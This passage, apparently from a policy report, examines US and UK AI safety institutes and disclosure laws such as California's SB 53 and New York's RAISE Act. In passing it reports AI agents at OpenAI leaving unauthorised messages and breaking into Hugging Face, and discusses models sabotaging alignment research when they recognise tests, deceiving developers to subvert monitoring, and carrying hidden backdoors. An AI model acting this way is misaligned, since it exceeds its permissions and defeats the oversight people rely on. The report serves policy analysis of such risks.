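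The British government also used its institute's people when AI became urgent, which the American government did not do. In September 2026 it made Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer, the institute's vice-chair and the security adviser to a new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In October the institute, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre announced measures against AI risks, including changes to legislation and a new system for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

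Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies share models with it partly because it is not a regulator. If ministers gave it the power to punish companies, they might share less voluntarily, and the law would have to require what they now offer.

### What the law protects

Neither the American nor the British institute has a law of its own. A commerce secretary created the American one, and later secretaries kept it. The British one is a directorate of a government department, so ministers could merge or close it in an ordinary reorganisation. Neither institute can stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

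A law such as H.R. 9363 would make the American institute harder to abolish. It would not by itself protect the institute's ability to publish, since officials paused its reports in June without abolishing it. To protect publication, Congress could require the institute to release a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, with secret details removed. A right to test models would need separate provisions, such as the compulsory testing that Amodei has proposed.

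The table applies the five-part test for erosion to both institutes.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed twice, with acknowledged successors | Changed in 2025, with an acknowledged successor |
| Staff | Number unknown; at least three directors since 2024 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; later number unknown |
| Resources | Budget flat at $10 million; agreements with five companies instead of two | Budget down from £66 million to £60 million, then flat; early access continues |
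| Authority | None over companies; a consulting role for NIST under the June order | None over companies; its vice-chair advises the AI Taskforce |
| Output | Testing continues; officials reportedly paused public reports in June | Testing and public reports continue |

The American institute has kept its technical function but lost some of its influence. It never had formal authority, but before June it was the main federal body testing frontier models. Afterwards, three other agencies had the lead. The British institute has weakened little so far, except that its budget will not keep up with the cost of its work.

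### Did the new names change the mission?

Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, explains that Trump declared "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI on September 29, when politicians and technology companies were worried about public hostility to AI. The American institute's name was changed to match, so its latest name indicates little about its work. The 2025 renamings are more significant because both governments announced new priorities with them.

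Some evidence suggests that the capacity survived. After its 2025 renaming, the American institute signed up three more companies and gained access to classified settings. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the institute has the right focus and needs only more capacity. The new name may even have protected it. Budd, a Republican, defended its work as a way of keeping America ahead of China, which would have been harder if the institute had still carried the name it was given under Biden. In Britain, supporters of the change said that security had always been central to the institute's work, according to Improve the News' *UK*.

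The opposite view rests on the institutes' current duties. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in American policy from safety, which includes giving AI the right values, to security, which includes protecting AI from cyberattacks. According to NIST's current description, the US institute is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The description mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The institute must also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, an unusual duty for a neutral tester.

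The word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal for automated research, because when a model recognises tests, its willingness to sabotage alignment research is much harder to demonstrate than its ability to write working attack code. But the list only gives examples, and some members of Congress read the mission more broadly. Obernolte cited OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in July as a reason to strengthen the institute.

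In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected in 2025 that the government institute's new remit dropped bias in AI systems. The mission did shrink in that respect, but the government institute's research on losing control of AI grew after the renaming, since both its sabotage tests and the Alignment Project came later. It kept its mission on loss of control, the subject that matters most for crunch time. The American institute has the technical ability to do such work but no clear instruction to do it.

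### Could the institutes run their own research agents?

Testing a model for a few weeks is different from using thousands of copies of it to do safety research. Money is one obstacle. A researcher who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's top users do would need at least $1.75 million a year. If an institute spent its whole budget on agents and nothing on salaries, it could support this many people working at that rate:

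| Annual budget | People |
|---|---|
| $10 million (US institute, 2026) | 5 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 11 |
| $78 million (UK institute's £60 million, at $1.30 to the pound) | 44 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 57 |

The British institute can stretch its budget by using public supercomputers, but it can run a company's closed model on them only if the company hands over the weights. It could run open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to use. By the institute's own figures on hacking, these models would be four to seven months behind the best. At the tenfold pace Davidson imagined, that delay would equal roughly three to six years of ordinary progress. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are also both Chinese, and one of the American institute's jobs is to look for hidden backdoors in Chinese models.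 Neither government would be comfortable relying on them for safety research without a lot of checking.

For the newest models, both institutes depend on what companies choose to give them. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to provide the US government with staff, earlier access and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This could let the American institute do much more than its budget allows. But Anthropic didn't say how much compute it would provide or for how long, and it named no auditor, so the promise has the same faults as OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. A government institute might also hesitate to publish a harsh report on the company that supplies its computing power.

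Britain's access also depends on Washington. As written, the June directive barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would include most of the British institute's staff, even though they had helped to test Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier. Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing new models with other governments. An agreement between the two countries to exempt each other's testers from such orders would require little of either, and it would be much easier to negotiate before the next emergency than during it.

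## Disclosure norms and the laws that adopted them

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a fuller kind of model card that also describes safeguards, although no law required one. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish much the same information with each new frontier model, and New York will do so from January 2027. In June 2026 US officials reportedly paused public reports on AI models by the government's own testing institute, but the companies kept publishing theirs.

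Disclosure has moved further from voluntary practice to legal duty than any other foothold, so it is the best case for judging whether a law can preserve one.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had signed by July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws, protect unreleased model weights, report publicly on what their models can do, and empower their safety teams. The commitments stayed in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

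At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 only 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting development, but several companies have since weakened that commitment. Only six frameworks listed automated AI research as a danger, and those from Meta, xAI and Nvidia were among the ones that omitted it.

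The most thorough check on the White House commitments is a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored the companies separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

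The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores match the lower figure. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%.

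Some of the individual indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| What the company had to show | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described what its models could do, which customers want to know anyway. To earn the point for empowering a safety team, a company had to name the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it, because their teams' assessments were part of the pre-launch process. OpenAI, which had dissolved its Superalignment team seven months before the cut-off, missed the point despite its high total.

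A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights, but it has a less obvious need to hide a safety team's authority. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed.

### Late and missing reports

Google and xAI also had disclosure lapses in 2025, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4, and the public was using both models in the meantime.

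Anthropic has reported smaller lapses of its own. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company deserves credit for admitting a missed deadline that outsiders would probably never have noticed, but it then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

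### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a transparency report before or when they release each new model. A system card containing the required information counts as the report.

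New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. The final text, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to enforce the act.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign. One measure in the code, quoted by METR, has each company define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The EU also relies less on public disclosure than California does. Companies post California's reports on their websites but send the EU equivalents directly to regulators, according to the law firm DWT (2025).

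| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed to include those above 10^25 |
| Documents | Public framework, and a public report with each new model | Same as California | Framework and model report, mainly for the regulator |
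| Internal use | Framework must cover it; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | Risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

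The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is less than the cost of a year of agent time for one of OpenAI's heaviest users. A 3% European fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion.

Earlier versions of both states' laws were stronger. New York's original act required an annual independent audit, banned companies from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and they removed the audit requirement and the ban and reduced the fines, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In California, amendments cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped public disclosure of assessments of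 internal use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies already did. The law now stops those companies from quietly giving up the practice and extends it to large developers that had been careless about it. It adds little to what the most open companies already published. New York may go further in time, because its new office can write rules that require additional reports.

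### Internal deployment and the staff who see it

SB 53 covers internal deployment more fully than the White House commitments did. A company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But it must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For a model that only its researchers use, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, and the public cannot request that summary.

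Three months between summaries is a long time for this kind of risk. OpenAI's agents went from leaving one another unauthorised messages to breaking into Hugging Face in about seven weeks, so a similar escalation could easily happen between two summaries.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in as a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition requires death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a test, but of hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

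California also protects employees who report dangers if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, as it would for much of a typical safety team. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously and must share the reports with directors every quarter.

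However, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not list outside evaluators. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and an employee in his position would have trouble relying on this part of the law. New York's original act also protected employees, but the amendments removed those protections.

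### The first alleged violation

An early dispute over SB 53 shows that compliance can depend on how a company words its framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

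Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He told Fortune that the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If Anthropic had promised tests every three months in a framework that SB 53 covered, finishing three days late could have cost it up to $1 million. A lawyer might reasonably advise the company to promise tests "at appropriate intervals" instead.

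### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, arguing that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update.

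A bipartisan House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the same effort, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

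Preemption could therefore strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act would bring back the independent audits that New York dropped, and the Senate draft would give the government a power that neither state has. The danger is that Congress overrides the state laws and replaces them with a weaker federal duty, or none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. The state laws have survived so far largely because Congress has not agreed on a replacement.

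### Risk reports

A system card usually describes one model when it is released. In a risk report, a company argues that its safeguards are good enough for all its models together.

Anthropic worked towards this format in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did not want to rely only on its increasingly subjective judgement that its models were below the threshold for automated research. For a model above the threshold, its policy at the time required an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing bad aims and explaining what Anthropic had done about them. Anthropic then published regular reports on all its deployed models under version 3.0 of the policy.

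This kind of argument is more useful to a reader than a list of test scores because outsiders can check its steps. If Anthropic argues that sabotage is unlikely because its monitors would catch it, an outsider who has tested the monitors can judge whether they would. METR's November review checked the argument in the section on automated research, but after Anthropic's redactions the public mostly had to trust METR's conclusions.

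Neither state requires a company to let outsiders review its risk assessments. Under SB 53, a company's framework must explain its approach to using third parties, and each transparency report must state how far they were involved. A company that involved no third parties could meet the reporting requirement by saying so.

### What outsiders learn about automated research

The information most useful for preparing for automated research is still largely voluntary:

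| Information | What companies have published | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Agents' running time at OpenAI; the 26% of work that AI leads at Anthropic | Nothing |
| Abilities of internal models | Some test results; OpenAI's pretraining loss | Confidential summaries of risk assessments |
| Safety share | Anthropic's 6% of research compute, for one week | Nothing |
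| Incidents | OpenAI's accounts of several, including the Hugging Face break-in | Confidential reports of the gravest kinds; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

The pretraining loss was a surprising addition. On November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models over the years had predicted unseen text from its own code. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a better model has a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in four would have a loss equal to the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

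In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, because each further improvement takes a larger increase in computing power. The figures gave outsiders evidence of faster progress inside a company without having to wait for it to release a product.

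Cotra had expected companies to keep secret how fast they find new algorithms, but OpenAI published a closely related measure during intense competition. This is good evidence that disclosure can increase under competitive pressure. However, OpenAI chose the measure and the date, outsiders can't repeat the test on its private code, and the company can stop publishing at any time. A falling loss also doesn't show whether AI agents caused the improvement or whether the models are safe.

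Kaplan wrote in his December post on measuring capabilities that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan counted the same stages of training as the laws do, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not legally frontier models, and the company publishes system cards for them by choice.

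Better algorithms will widen this gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and algorithms then become three times as efficient in a year. The company could then train an equally capable model with about 0.67 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold. New York's original act also covered models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a frontier model's output, but the amendments removed that coverage. Outsiders can't easily tell when a model falls below the threshold, because Kaplan says public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

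Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definition every year, but legislators would have to adopt them. The EU's threshold is lower, which leaves more margin before it needs changing.

### Disclosure without the power to act

Sceptics of voluntary footholds could accept that disclosure has lasted but still think it changes little. California and New York can fine a company that hides a danger or ignores its own framework, but the laws don't let either state hold back a model on the grounds that its system card describes a serious danger. Disclosure may also have lasted because it requires so little of companies. They kept publishing reports while weakening their promises to pause, and Wang and colleagues' study found that companies were far more likely to describe their models than to show that a safety team had any authority.

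Publication does give outsiders something to act on. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. Obernolte used the July break-in to argue for a stronger federal testing institute. These effects are slow and uncertain, and they depend on outsiders having time to read the documents, but a confidential record would not have produced them.

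SB 53 could also make a promise about resources enforceable. If a company wrote into its framework that at least 5% of its research compute would go to safety every quarter, but provided only 2%, the attorney general could sue. Nobody had that option over OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge. The company could still remove the promise but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The fine would be small, and competitive pressure would discourage any company from volunteering first. Still, a safety team could ask for such a clause now, without waiting for Congress.

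For internal deployment, the most useful change may be to send the existing reports to people who can assess them. New York's office is allowed to share its summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, which could include the federal testing institute. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints, but it gives no such permission for the internal-use summaries, which it restricts to staff with a specific need to know. An institute that received the summaries could ask the company for access to the model while only the company's researchers were using it.
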